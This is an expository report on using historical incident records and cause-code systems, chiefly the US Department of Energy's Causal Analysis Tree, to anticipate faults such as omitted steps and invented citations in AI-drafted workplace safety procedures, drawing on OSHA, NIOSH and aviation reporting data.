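# Using historical incident records to anticipate failures of AI-written safety documents

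## Safety documents, incident records and hazard analysis

A lockout procedure is a written list of steps that isolates a machine from its energy before someone repairs it. In January 2006, a lumber mill in South Carolina had one for its debarker, a machine with toothed rolls that strip the bark from logs. The procedure included steps for switching off the breakers and locking the air valve, but none for bleeding, blocking or checking the compressed air left in the system, according to *Millwright Killed When Pinned Between the Feed Rolls of a Debarker* (2007), a report by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). A mechanic welding new metal onto the teeth put his head between the rolls, and he was killed when the air pressure cycled and the rolls closed.

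People wrote that procedure. *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?*, an EHS Today article by Rick Tobin, who heads a safety-training company, describes an invented modern counterpart written by AI. A safety manager asks an AI system for a compliant lockout procedure for clearing jams. The draft covers shutdown, isolation, locks, verification and restart, and includes a quiz, but like the earlier procedure it leaves out stored air pressure. The manager adds the company logo and issues it.

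If the same gaps appear in human-written and AI-written safety documents, decades of records about bad human instructions might help people find faults in AI drafts before anyone gets hurt. A safety document is any text people rely on to avoid harm, such as a work procedure, a risk assessment or an emergency plan. It counts as AI-written if a language model drafted all or most of it, even if a person edited it later. A document fault is a defect in the text itself, such as a missing step or a wrong limit, not a worker's departure from a correct text.

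That last distinction can be hard to draw in real cases. The mechanic at the mill had locked two of six electrical disconnects and had not locked the air line, although the procedure had a step for it, so even a perfect step for bleeding the air might not have saved him. But the procedure gave the air valve's location as the "right-bottom side of the debarker", and getting there meant climbing to a catwalk, walking 20 feet and going down steep steps at the back. He had also never done this repair before.

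### How much of this writing AI already does

The most useful count comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. For *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked HSE staff for examples and ran an anonymous survey between August and November 2024, mostly through LinkedIn. After removing 47 duplicates, wish lists and other invalid entries, they had 247 uses of AI from 14 sectors, 150 of them from the survey. Software then grouped the descriptions by similar wording. Generating health and safety documents was the largest named category, with 25.1% of the uses, or about 62.

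That is a quarter of the reported uses, not a quarter of British firms. The respondents chose to take part, and Chambers and colleagues warn that the sample does not represent industry as a whole. In a check of 100 entries, the sorting software was right 87% of the time, give or take 6.6 points. Respondents named generative AI in 61.5% of the document cases, so the number in which a language model drafted text may be nearer 40 than 62, though some of the rest could have involved language models under another label.

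In one entry, for example, a company reported that GPT-4 writes its safety documents with more than 90% accuracy and described the system as fully operational. The field for assurance, meant for things like audits and performance tests, says "N/A", which makes the 90% hard to interpret. Managers did review the output, and the company kept the model away from high-risk work. HSE's position is that the law requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects workplace safety, which seems to include using AI to write risk assessments.

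The British survey is two years old, and use has probably grown since. *The Safety Shift* (2026), by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, surveyed 1,053 American environment, health and safety managers in February and March 2026. About 20% reported extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, 62% moderate or limited use, and 2% none. Wolters Kluwer sells safety software, and the percentages cover every kind of AI, including incident prediction and data analysis, so the share using AI to draft documents may be much lower. The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP, 2026) reported in February that most of its members were still exploring AI, but that those who used it saved significant time on reports, policies and training materials.

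### What an incident record contains

An incident record is a report of an accident, a near miss or a violation. It usually combines a narrative in ordinary words with coded fields that a computer can count. Some systems add a cause code, a category that an investigator picks from a fixed list to explain the incident. The US Department of Energy, for example, has cause codes for faulty written instructions.

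After a workplace injury in the United States, the employer fills in forms for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describing what the worker was doing just before, what happened, what the injury was and what object or substance did the harm. According to OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Case Detail Data Dictionary* (2026), the agency runs AI software over these narratives, with some manual review, to remove personal details. A Bureau of Labor Statistics program then uses the narratives to assign codes for the type of injury, the part of the body, the event and the source, but only at a broad two-digit level. The coded file for 2025 is due by January 2027. No field records the written procedure the worker was following, or who or what wrote it.

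After a death or a catastrophe, OSHA inspects the site and its staff write a summary of the events and their causes. OSHA's *Investigation Summaries* covers investigations from 1984 onward. Screening removes personal information from each summary and adds keywords. The Department of Labor's *DOL OSHA Enforcement* dataset attaches codes for the event type, an environmental factor and a human factor.

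Even so, the resulting record can lack detail. In a 1989 case in OSHA's *Accident Report Detail*, two employees were cleaning a mechanical press with none of its controls turned off when the piston of an air cylinder blew up and killed one of them. The narrative is five sentences long, and the table under it lists a fatality, a concussion and "Occupation not reported". Readers can't tell from the record whether the plant had a written procedure, or whether the procedure mentioned the air cylinder. The ten-page debarker report does include this kind of information, but NIOSH investigates only when a participating state notifies it or someone requests its help, and in the debarker case the notice came two months after the death.

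Reporting bias is the difference between the incidents that happen and those that people notice, report and code. It can arise at every one of these stages. A mechanic who spots a missing step and works around it may leave no record. An employer may describe the injury well without mentioning the paperwork, since the form has no question about it. OSHA cautions that it built the database behind its summaries to manage its own work, and that anyone using the data for a new purpose should check them against the case file.

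### Looking for harm before it happens

A prospective hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, made before the harm occurs. The three methods relevant here differ greatly in how much they rely on past incidents.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts or, for a task, a list of steps. For each one, the team writes down how it could fail, what would follow and what would catch the failure. In the traditional version, the team then scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where a high detection score means the failure is hard to catch, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. A failure with severity 9, occurrence 3 and detection 7 gets 189. Past incidents can inform all three scores, but occurrence depends on them most because it estimates how often the failure happens. If a team scores occurrence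 as 2 when it should be 6, the risk priority number is a third of what it should be. AI-written text has little history on which to base the occurrence score.

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team usually starts with a drawing of pipes and instruments and a statement of what each section should do. The team then combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure to identify possible deviations. For example, "reverse" and "flow" give liquid running backwards, and the team asks what could cause that, what would result and what protects against it. The method also works on the steps of a written procedure. Team members use past incidents they know about to judge whether a deviation is credible. Chambers and colleagues found companies using generative AI to help with these studies, so the hazard analysis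 can itself be an AI-written safety document.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what and the feedback each controller gets. They then ask whether each command would be unsafe if it were missing, given in the wrong situation, given too early, too late or out of order, or stopped too soon or continued too long. A command to open train doors, for instance, is unsafe while the train is moving. Finally, they look for conditions that could produce the unsafe command, such as a broken sensor or a misleading instruction. Past accidents help analysts choose the losses and check their scenarios. The method does not need probabilities, so it is affected least if past incident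 counts turn out to be a poor guide.

### How a language model writes a procedure

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model on a large body of text to predict the next token, then train it further on tasks and on ratings of its answers. When someone asks for a procedure, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, without checking the text against the actual equipment.

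Omissions, where a needed step, hazard or requirement is absent, can occur because AI produces probable text. Lockout procedures resemble one another, so a draft is likely to follow the usual pattern (shut down, isolate, lock, verify) whether or not the machine has an air cylinder. If the prompt doesn't mention the cylinder, the draft can omit the step for it and still read as complete. Fabrications, where the text states a fact, source or event that does not exist, tend to appear where the pattern calls for a specific detail, like a clause number or an inspection date, and AI fills in a plausible one. Tobin's example is a refresher interval that AI may invent because similar training topics have one.

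Drafts can also include text that would be correct in another jurisdiction. Tobin warns of drafts that apply a federal rule where a state's rule is stricter, or that mix American and Canadian terms. Tobin thinks the worst drafts are "80% right" but lack the part that matters most. This is a practitioner's opinion without counts to support it, and Tobin's company sells training, but the way models work makes it plausible.

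The same prompt can also yield one draft with a bleeding step and one without, because the software usually picks each token partly at random, weighted by the probabilities. Turning the randomness down helps but does not guarantee identical text, since small numerical differences in the computation can change a close choice, and vendors replace their models from time to time. A reviewer's approval of one draft therefore does not cover later drafts from the same prompt.

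Current systems do better than this description suggests, because they can search for the regulation, read the manufacturer's manual and check their drafts against both. That helps when the missing fact is written down somewhere. But the written procedure for the mill's 1962 debarker did not give the route to the air valve, so somebody had to walk the catwalk to find it.

### Names, frequencies and consequences

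Applying old incident records to new safety documents can mean three different things, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another.

The claim may be that categories from past incident records can also describe errors in AI-written documents. To test this, researchers could give coders a set of faulty AI drafts and check whether they find a category for each fault and agree with each other. A missing bleeding step is easy to classify because it is an omission whoever wrote the document. An invented regulation is harder to classify, because a coder could file it under "wrong information", but a reviewer reading that label would miss the most important fact, that the source does not exist.

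They may mean that old frequencies can predict AI errors, so that if omissions dominate the old files they will dominate the new drafts. This asks far more of the records. Write *f* for how often documents contain a given fault, *h* for the chance that the fault leads to an incident, and *r* for the chance that someone reports the incident and codes it correctly. The number of records showing that fault is then proportional to

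*f* × *h* × *r*

and the records alone cannot separate the three. Take some invented numbers. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 procedures omit a step and 5 in every 1,000 give a wrong limit. One omission in 20 leads to an incident, against one wrong limit in five. Investigators correctly record 30% of the omission incidents and 60% of the others. The files will show wrong limits twice as often as omissions, although omissions are four times as common in the documents.

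Switching from human writers to a language model very likely changes *f*. It may also change *h*, if reviewers check a polished draft less carefully. There is also no single human rate to use as a baseline. *Application of large language models as decision support tools* cites multiple studies in which the quality and completeness of risk assessments varied substantially between sectors and organisations. The new *f* can only come from counts from AI-written documents.

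Or they may mean that the consequences of past incidents show which errors matter. This seems the safest of the three claims, because compressed air moves a steel roll with the same force whoever wrote the procedure. *Circumstances of fatal lockout/tagout-related injuries in manufacturing* (2008) analysed OSHA's narratives of such deaths in American factories from 1984 to 1997. The most common causes were being caught or crushed by the machine, electrocution, and colliding with an object. A reviewer who has twenty minutes to check an AI draft can use these causes to decide which steps to check first, without knowing how often the model gets them wrong.

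Each incident record covers the consequences of one fault at one site, so the records don't show how much harm the same fault could do if it were repeated widely. A company that generates procedures for 200 machines from a single prompt could put the same omission into all of them. Copied templates have always had some of this risk, but a template's text stays the same from one copy to the next, so a correction to one shows what to fix in the others.

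## The US Department of Energy's cause codes for faulty written instructions

The US Department of Energy, which owns nuclear weapons plants, laboratories and clean-up sites, has 16 cause codes for faults in written instructions. An investigator at one of its sites would probably code the missing bleeding step in the mill's lockout procedure as A5B2C08, "Incomplete/situation not covered". If a fault in an AI-written procedure fits none of the 16 codes, an incident form with a single box for "procedure" is unlikely to describe it.

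### How the tree works

The codes are part of the Causal Analysis Tree. The Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024), technical standard DOE-STD-1197, includes the tree and describes every code. Sites enter their reportable incidents in a database called the Occurrence Reporting and Processing System (ORPS). Each site can choose how to investigate, but it has to report the causes in a common framework, which the tree provides, so that other sites can learn from them. Sites filed 4,027 reports in fiscal years 2022 to 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026).

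The tree has three levels. Level A has seven branches: design and engineering, equipment and material, human performance, management, communication, training, and other problems such as the weather. Level B divides each branch into groups, and level C gives the specific cause. In A5B2C08, A5 is the communication branch, B2 is the content of written documents, and C08 is the eighth cause in that group. Many titles include "LTA", which stands for "less than adequate". One incident can have several codes.

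Codes from the human performance branch, A3, describe errors by individuals, and the Department intends investigators to pair them with codes from other branches. Suppose a worker skips a step because the procedure puts three actions on one line. The investigator could code the skipped step as A3B1C14, "Improper sequence of actions performed", and the crowded line as A5B1C01, "Format deficiencies". The first code on its own might lead a company to retrain the worker and leave the procedure unchanged. Pairing is not a strict rule, and the number of pairings depends on how serious the incident is.

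Coupling also works in the other direction. When an investigator finds a communication fault, the Department advises considering which A3 codes might explain it. For a human-written procedure, that could mean asking what the writer overlooked, but it's much less clear what to do when a language model wrote the text.

The 2024 edition retired 12 codes for human error and added 18, but it changed little in the communication branch. All 16 codes for written text have the same titles as in the Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis Tree* (2011), and the group headings differ only in a few plurals. An analyst can therefore count document faults across both editions without converting any codes. The 2024 writing team removed the examples and suggested corrective actions from the code descriptions, reasoning that the needed correction should be clear once an investigator has found a specific cause.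 This suggests a useful test for any code applied to an AI-written document, which is whether the code makes clear what needs correcting.

### Presentation, content and the fit with AI drafts

The seven presentation codes (group A5B1) apply when the information is accurate but its presentation makes it hard to use. A format deficiency might be a step that contains several actions, or one that names a single action but takes several steps in practice. The branching code covers procedures that repeatedly refer the reader to other procedures, a problem the Department associates with using one procedure for several slightly different facilities. Other codes cover checklists without a separate tick space for each action, poor drawings and charts, steps in the wrong order, and revised steps that aren't marked as revised. The code for unclear wording includes text that is too difficult for its users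 and team instructions that don't give each member a role.

The nine content codes (group A5B2) apply to any document people use to do work, including procedures, work orders and manuals. Faults in engineering documents belong in the design branch. Faults in a risk assessment could be coded either way, depending on whether people work from it directly.

Some of the code titles are misleading. The description of "Limit inaccuracies" covers limits that are unclear or given as a plus-or-minus range instead of absolute values, though the title suggests wrong numbers. An investigator who reads the description, as the Department requires, might code a clearly printed but wrong pressure limit as A5B2C07, "Facts wrong/requirements not correct". "Difficult to implement" is for rules that people didn't follow because they had no practical way to, or because doing so would have held up production.

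The most useful distinction is between A5B2C07 and A5B2C08. According to notes in the standard, A5B2C07 is for problems with information that is in the document, and A5B2C08 is for information that is missing. *Analysis of ISM Activity-level Work Planning and Control Within DOE* (Domotor, 2013) describes custodians who removed sludge from a special vacuum cleaner without the radiation permit they needed. Their work document covered using the vacuum but not cleaning it, so it would have left them unprotected even if every sentence in it was correct.

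The table matches each code with a hypothetical failure that a language model could plausibly produce. The verdicts on fit come from comparing the code descriptions with how models write, not from a trial with coders. A good fit means a reviewer could tell from the code what to correct. A partial fit means an investigator could use the code, but it would leave out information that matters for the correction. No fit means the code describes a fault that comes from a different way of producing text.

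| Code | AI output failure | Example | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5B1C01 Format deficiencies | Several actions in one step | "Shut down, isolate and lock the conveyor" is a single step | Good |
| A5B1C02 Improper referencing or branching | References to procedures that the site doesn't have | Step 6 sends the crew to a confined-space procedure nobody has written | Partial |
| A5B1C03 Checklist LTA | One box for several checks | One box covers "all energy sources isolated" | Good |
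| A5B1C04 Deficiencies in user aids | A neat diagram with an error in it | The drawing shows the drain valve on the wrong side of the pump | Partial |
| A5B1C05 Recent changes not made apparent to user | Unrequested changes during an update | A request to revise step 3 also alters step 9 | Partial |
| A5B1C06 Wrong sequence | Plausible steps in an unsafe order | The worker opens the guard before releasing the air pressure | Good |
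| A5B1C07 Unclear/complex wording or grammar | Fluent but vague instructions | "Ensure adequate ventilation", with no airflow and nobody responsible | Good |
| A5B2C01 Limit inaccuracies | A wrong limit, clearly stated | The maximum pressure is 150 psi in the draft and 50 psi in the manual | Partial |
| A5B2C02 Difficult to implement | A step the equipment doesn't allow | "Padlock the valve", which has nowhere to attach a padlock | Good |
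| A5B2C03 Data/computations wrong/incomplete | An error in a calculation | 100 psi becomes 69 kPa instead of 690 | Good |
| A5B2C04 Equipment identification LTA | A generic name | "Close the main valve", where there are three | Good |
| A5B2C05 Ambiguous instructions/requirements | Sections that conflict | Section 2 requires two workers and section 5 allows one | Good |
| A5B2C06 Typographical error | A slip at the keyboard | "Close vavle 12" | No fit |
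| A5B2C07 Facts wrong/requirements not correct | A wrong, outdated or invented fact | The draft cites a regulation that doesn't exist | Partial |
| A5B2C08 Incomplete/situation not covered | A missing hazard or step | No step bleeds the compressed air | Good |
| A5B2C09 Wrong revision used | Use of an unreviewed draft | The crew prints a draft generated after the approved one | Partial |

Nine codes fit the AI faults well. Some of the others are close but fit only partly. For example, the branching code covers too many references, while the AI fault is a reference that leads nowhere. A wrong diagram is hard to classify because the whole presentation group is for accurate information.

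The good fit for omissions probably matters most, because omissions are prominent in the Department's own history. Domotor started with 3,703 ORPS reports from 2010 to 2012, kept the 2,490 from defence nuclear sites, and picked out 1,236 with cause codes related to planning and controlling work. Domotor then looked at which codes appeared together. The five most common pairs all included the code for poorly defined, understood or enforced management expectations. "Incomplete/situation not covered" was the other code in the second most common pair, and the only code for written text in the top five. Headquarters staff also assign keywords to each report, separately from the sites' cause codes. Based on those keywords, 703 reports involved deficient procedures or documents, more than any other work-planning topic.

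These are counts of incidents, not of faulty documents, and Domotor points out that the data leave out the much larger amount of work done safely. The data are also over a decade old, and the Department of Energy's summary for 2022 to 2025 gives totals without causes. Contractors may never determine the causes of many smaller problems. The department's *Managing Safety Issues* (2024) reports that eight contractors had determined the causes of only 1 to 23% of the safety issues that reviewers examined, and that contractor staff had recorded hundreds of violations as optional improvements, suggestions or lessons learned.

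### Faults with no code of their own

If an AI-written procedure cites a section of the federal lockout rule that doesn't exist, the nearest code is A5B2C07, which covers incorrect information, outdated requirements, and text that doesn't match the current state of the equipment. Someone can usually correct those errors by looking up the right fact. With a fabricated citation, the investigator has to find out whether any real rule supports the instruction, whether the draft's other citations are also false, and which other documents came from the same system. A5B2C07 is too broad for fabrications by the writing team's own test, which is that a specific cause should make the correction clear.

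People can invent citations too. The tree has a code for someone who does this to cause harm, A3B4C02, "Intentional violation", but that code depends on the person's intention, so it doesn't help classify a plausible section number that a model invented.

A draft can also quote a real, current rule correctly but take it from the wrong jurisdiction. The tree's suitable code for this error, A1B1C03, is in the design branch and covers wrong standards or requirements used as input to a design. For a work procedure, the investigator has to use the content codes instead. If a draft gives a federal rule where the state's rule is stricter, the text contains the wrong rule and omits the right one, so both A5B2C07 and A5B2C08 apply. An investigator can assign both, but an analyst who later wants to find every case of this error would still have to read the narratives.

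Differences between one run of a model and the next are also hard to code. The tree's change management group (A4B5) has codes for changes that nobody assessed, communicated or verified, but they suit changes that somebody decided to make. When a model regenerates a procedure to update one step, it may also alter a torque value two pages later, and nobody marks the change because nobody knows about it. If someone kept the old file, comparing it with the new one would reveal the change.

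The code "Wrong revision used" helps only if each draft has its own number. Two supervisors might generate procedures from the same prompt and label both "Revision 3". If the drafts conflict, the closest code is probably A5B2C05, which covers different requirements in different procedures for the same task. That code describes the conflict but not its source, so the company might correct both documents and later generate another conflicting version.

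The tree has no code for one fault copied across many sites either. A4B1C06 covers a failure to use earlier experience to prevent a recurrence, so it could apply to the second accident from a shared text but not to the first. Domotor reports that, long before language models, assessments by the Department and its contractors had found over-reliance on computer-based hazard analysis tools and on "canned" controls, which are standard precautions that people select from a list. Domotor recommended checking whether those tools were effective and up to date. Old ORPS reports may therefore contain a precedent for copied AI faults, but searching by cause code will not find it.

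### Codes that should become rarer

Typing errors should nearly disappear from AI-written documents. Models rarely misspell common words, and a wrong digit in a draft likely comes from a bad prediction or a bad source rather than a typing error. People can still introduce typing errors through the prompt. If a supervisor types 15 psi instead of 150, the model may repeat 15 throughout the procedure, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

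Bad grammar and untidy layouts should also become rarer, which would remove some of the faults under A5B1C01 and A5B1C07. A5B3C01, "Lack of written communication", covers jobs with no written instructions. These cases should become rarer too, because a model can draft a procedure in minutes. If the procedure is right, this could make work safer at small companies that never had time to write one.

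A drop in these codes would change the percentages for the others. For example, if 100 document faults include 20 typing and grammar errors and 40 omissions, removing those 20 errors would raise omissions from 40% to 50% of the total, even though the number of omissions stays the same. Reviewers may also lose a warning sign, since bad spelling sometimes shows that someone wrote a document in a hurry.

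### Slips, lapses and the reviewer

The human performance branch sorts errors by how people control their actions. Skill-based errors happen during practised work that people do mostly without thinking. They include slips, where someone does something other than what they intended, and lapses, where memory fails. Rule-based errors come from applying the wrong "if this, then that" rule. Knowledge-based errors happen in unfamiliar situations, where people have no rule and must reason from what they understand.

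*Causal Analysis* (Hobbs, 2024), a presentation by a member of the standard's writing team, gives the chance of an error as about 1 in 10,000 for skill-based work, 1 in 1,000 for rule-based work and 1 in 2 for knowledge-based work. Of actual errors, 25% are skill-based, 60% rule-based and 15% knowledge-based. The skill-based share is presumably this high because people do so much familiar work. The slide doesn't give a source for these figures, so they are best treated as rough guides. They also depend on how familiar a task is to a person and how much attention they give it, and neither can be carried over to a language model.

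At first glance, though, some of a model's omissions look like slips. A3B1C13, "Routine action took over unfamiliar activity", describes two tasks that start the same way, where the more practised one takes over. A draft that follows the usual lockout pattern and never gets to the compressed air seems to match. But the code explains the error by the person's habits and unconscious control of movement, so it suggests remedies such as fewer distractions or a deliberate pause before the unusual step. Those do nothing for a model. (Language models do have a component called attention, but it is a calculation of how much the other tokens in the text should influence the one being processed.)

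A model's output depends on the prompt, the documents supplied with it, the model version and the settings for randomness. A3 has no code for any of these. The Department tells investigators to establish what each person knew, was trying to do and was paying attention to at critical points. For a model, the closest equivalent would be a saved prompt and a list of the files it searched. With those, an investigator can at least check whether the files included the machine's manual.

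The same branch describes the person reviewing the draft much better. A safety manager might approve 40 AI drafts without trouble and then skim the next one. A3B2C11 fits this case because it covers people who default to a course of action that has worked many times before instead of assessing the current situation. If the vendor has replaced the model since the last draft, A3B3C04 may also fit, since it describes a review by someone who believed the process hadn't changed. A manager who takes the familiar headings as proof that the procedure is complete may be showing confirmation bias, which is A3B3C03.

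The old reports may contain useful evidence about such reviews, but extracting it will take work. "Check of work was LTA" was part of the third most common code pair in Domotor's analysis, but the Department of Energy retired it in the 2024 edition. The Department explains that people have difficulty recognising their own errors, and that it takes hindsight to conclude that a check would have caught the problem. It offers two rule-based codes as possible equivalents but warns that no retired code has a single match, so analysts will probably have to reread the reports. They would also need to separate checks of documents from checks of physical work.

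Coupling can mislead an investigator who looks for a human error to go with a fault in AI-written text, because the obvious candidates are the person who wrote the prompt and the person who approved the draft. The investigator might then record an inattentive reviewer, when the company had given that person 200 procedures to approve in a week. The Department wants investigators to focus on what could have prevented an error rather than on who caused the incident, and in this case that focus leads to the management branch.

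### Management codes for quality and review

The main code for document quality is A4B2C06, which applies when an organisation had no adequate process for keeping its procedures, documents and records accurate and up to date. It would fit a company that lets supervisors generate and issue procedures without a system for checking them. An investigator could add A4B3C02, "Insufficient time allotted for task", for the manager with 200 drafts.

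Other codes cover specific failures in preparing the work. A4B3C06 applies when planners didn't use what people learned from a walkdown, an inspection of the site on foot. In one of Domotor's examples, scalding water burned a pipefitter who was tightening a new section of a steam condensate line. The walkdown had missed further isolation points because overhead pipes hid them, and the building was so old that no drawings showed what workers had installed. A model given every document at that site would have missed those points too. A4B5C13 covers changes whose accuracy nobody verified. It would apply if a company updated its procedures with AI and tested none of them on the equipment.

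Independent review has its own code, A1B4C01, but it is in the design branch and covers designs that skipped a required review or had a reviewer who wasn't independent. An investigator looking into a work procedure would more likely use A4B2C06, which doesn't separate a missing review from a poor one or from a slow update process. This distinction matters a lot for AI-written documents because a company may ask the model to check its own draft and record that as a review. Such a check can catch contradictions and missing sections, but if the prompt left out the air cylinder, the check may miss it for the same reason the draft did.

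### How the ABS map divides procedure faults

The *RCA Map*, a root cause chart from the risk consultancy ABS Group, has 20 codes for problems with procedures, divided into three groups. Seven codes are for cases where people didn't use the correct procedure, perhaps because it didn't exist or was hard to obtain. Eight are for cases where they used it incorrectly, for instance because the format was confusing or one step contained several actions. The other five are for procedures that were incorrect or incomplete.

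This arrangement separates wrong text from badly presented text, much as the Department's tree does, but it handles a few AI faults better. ABS Group's *Appropriate Procedure Incorrect/Incomplete* gives the example of a mechanic who miscalibrated a level alarm because the procedure had the wrong limits, so the alarm failed in an emergency. Here a wrong limit is clearly an error in content. The same page includes procedures that don't match the installed equipment, and recommends a technical review and a walkthrough.

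The map also distinguishes a specific missing step from a general lack of detail. In ABS Group's *Missing Steps/Content/Situation Not Covered*, the instruction is only to "replace the pump", but the job involves many actions, including an electrical lockout that the mechanic got wrong. In ABS Group's *Procedure Issue*, a new operator missed a critical step because the procedure was a reminder for experienced staff. AI drafts could easily have this second problem if the prompt doesn't specify who will use them.

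The map also has two features with no close equivalent among the Department's 16 codes. One is a code for overlaps or gaps between procedures, which could be useful when a company generates each document separately and each draft leaves a hazard to be covered in another. The other is a set of codes for inaccurate or incomplete risk assessment records, so an investigator doesn't have to decide whether a risk assessment counts as a work document or an engineering one. But ABS Group puts wrong facts, incorrect requirements and outdated content under one code, so an invented regulation would be as hard to pick out there as under A5B2C07.

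### Whether two investigators would choose the same code

*Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability* (Ross, Wallace and Davies, 2004) points out that a coding system is only as useful as the consensus its users can reach, so even codes that fit well on paper are of little use if investigators disagree about which one to assign. The Department's 2024 standard doesn't report a trial of whether investigators agree, so the evidence has to come from similar systems.

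The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two coders agree. It can flatter a system with one very common code, because coders who guess will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

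Suppose two investigators sort 100 document faults into "wrong" and "missing". Both choose "missing" for 60 and "wrong" for 20, so they agree on 80%. They disagree on the other 20, each choosing "missing" for ten. Each investigator therefore used "missing" 70% of the time, and chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52, which looks much less impressive than 80%. Not everyone accepts the correction, since a trained investigator who is unsure doesn't choose at random.

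*The Creation of a New Minor Event Coding Scheme* (Wallace, Ross and Davies, 2002) reports the closest case to the Department's, a test of the system that a British high-consequence industry, nuclear according to the paper's keywords, used to code minor events. The system produced replicable data, but its conclusions about causes failed the normal criteria for reliability. The researchers built a new model of human error for the industry, derived a new set of codes from it and ran another trial, with results they called very encouraging. After a six-month pilot, the industry began introducing the new system. Poor agreement can therefore be improved, but here that took a redesign and a test, and the old codes' years of use were no proof that people applied them consistently.

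Researchers have more often tested the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts the human and organisational causes of accidents into 19 categories. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) had 125 safety professionals, recruited from two-day training workshops, classify 95 causes from real industrial accidents, five for each category. They concluded that the system was reliable, both between coders and when the same person coded again, although training and the number of causes affected the result. Two of the researchers, Wiegmann and Shappell, had developed HFACS. The participants also received causes already extracted from the reports, whereas an investigator would first have to find them in a long narrative.

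Results from working organisations are less encouraging. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) tested air traffic controllers and human factors specialists in a small military organisation and found low consensus. Burnham, of the US Air Force Safety Center, wrote in a letter responding to another favourable study that the evidence so far was insufficient to support the reliability of HFACS. The Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the military version of HFACS was too unreliable.

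HFACS codes mostly require a judgement about why people acted as they did, which is harder than checking whether a step is on the page. Coders may therefore agree more often on the Department's document codes, particularly for plain omissions, and the standard tells investigators to get a copy of the document. AI faults that fall between codes, such as a clearly stated wrong limit or a real rule from another state, would be harder to classify. Until someone tests the full list on AI drafts, comparing broad groups, such as wrong information and missing information, would be safer than reading much into a small difference between two of the 16 codes.

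## Aviation and hospital reports: what the records leave out

Even if investigators always agreed on which codes to use, they could count only the incidents they learned about. Aviation and medicine have some of the best evidence on what the records leave out. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has compared two sets of records about the same problem, and hospital researchers have checked incident reports against patients' charts.

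### Mechanics, manuals and TAPES

American aviation rules require mechanics to use a manual for all maintenance work. When a job goes wrong, investigators often attribute it to "failure to follow procedures", which sounds like a worker's mistake. *Failure to Follow Written Procedures* (Drury, Barnes and Bryant, 2017), a study for the FAA, examines what contributes to these failures. It reviews more than 100 sources and groups the contributing factors into five categories, abbreviated as TAPES: task, actor, procedure document, environment and social.

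They tried it on 154 reports from 1999 to 2015 that aviation workers had sent voluntarily to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and on 94 accident reports from 2005 to 2015 by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. A report could have several contributing factors.

| TAPES category | What it covers | Voluntary reports | Accident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
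| Task | Problems with the job as the mechanic found it, and errors while doing it | 14% | 26% |
| Actor | The background and current state of the mechanic, supervisor or inspector | 9% | 3% |
| Procedure document | Text that is unavailable, out of date or poorly written | 58% | 6% |
| Environment | Working space, temperature and lighting | 7% | Under 1% |
| Social | Management, local habits and time pressure | 12% | 15% |
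| Unexplained | Too little information to classify | 1% | 32% |

The accident figures don't add up to 100%, and the study's summary gives slightly lower numbers for two of them (25% for task and 12% for social). These differences are small compared with the gap between 58% and 6%. In the voluntary reports, the document was a factor about six times as often as the worker. In the accident reports, it was a factor twice as often, but both figures are much smaller than the third of cases that nobody could explain.

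The 58% is a poor guide to how often documents are at fault. The voluntary reports came from a set of about 650 that an earlier search had picked out because they involved manuals, publications, logbook entries or procedures, so document problems were bound to be common among them. Drury and colleagues decline to draw any conclusion about the size of the effect. The category also includes documents that mechanics couldn't get hold of, which isn't a fault in the text. Within the 58%, the writing, production and revision of documents account for 20 points, and the rest is under "physical document". The share that concerns the text itself is therefore somewhere between 20% and 58% of the sampled reports.

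The 6% figure is probably too low. More than 70 of the 94 accident cases had only one contributing factor. Drury and colleagues attribute this to the NTSB's aim of finding a primary factor. If the primary factor is that a mechanic fitted a part backwards, the report may leave out the confusing diagram the mechanic was using. The full case files from before 2009 were also no longer available on the FAA's website.

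The samples also cover different kinds of flying, which could explain the gap. Scheduled airlines account for 124 of the voluntary reports but only nine of the accidents. However, the contributing factors in the voluntary reports didn't differ detectably between airlines, commuter operators and private aviation, so the difference in flying may explain little of the gap. That comparison was weak because the two smaller groups had only 16 and 14 reports.

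So we can't tell from the study how often the document, rather than the worker, was at fault. But it does show whether mechanics were ignoring their instructions. In both sets of records the most common pattern, at 60%, was "tries but fails to follow procedure". Mechanics wilfully ignored the procedure in 7% of the accident cases. "Failure to follow" accurately describes someone who tried to follow a bad page and couldn't, but it suggests correcting the mechanic when the page needs fixing.

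### What voluntary reports can show about frequency

The FAA describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and gives limited immunity to people who file reports. It pays for the system but doesn't run it because it wanted the reports to go to an independent body with no enforcement role, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a presentation by the system's director (Hooey, 2021), puts the total at more than 1.8 million reports, with about 100,000 arriving each year. Staff triage the reports by safety content, and the versions in the database have no identifying details.

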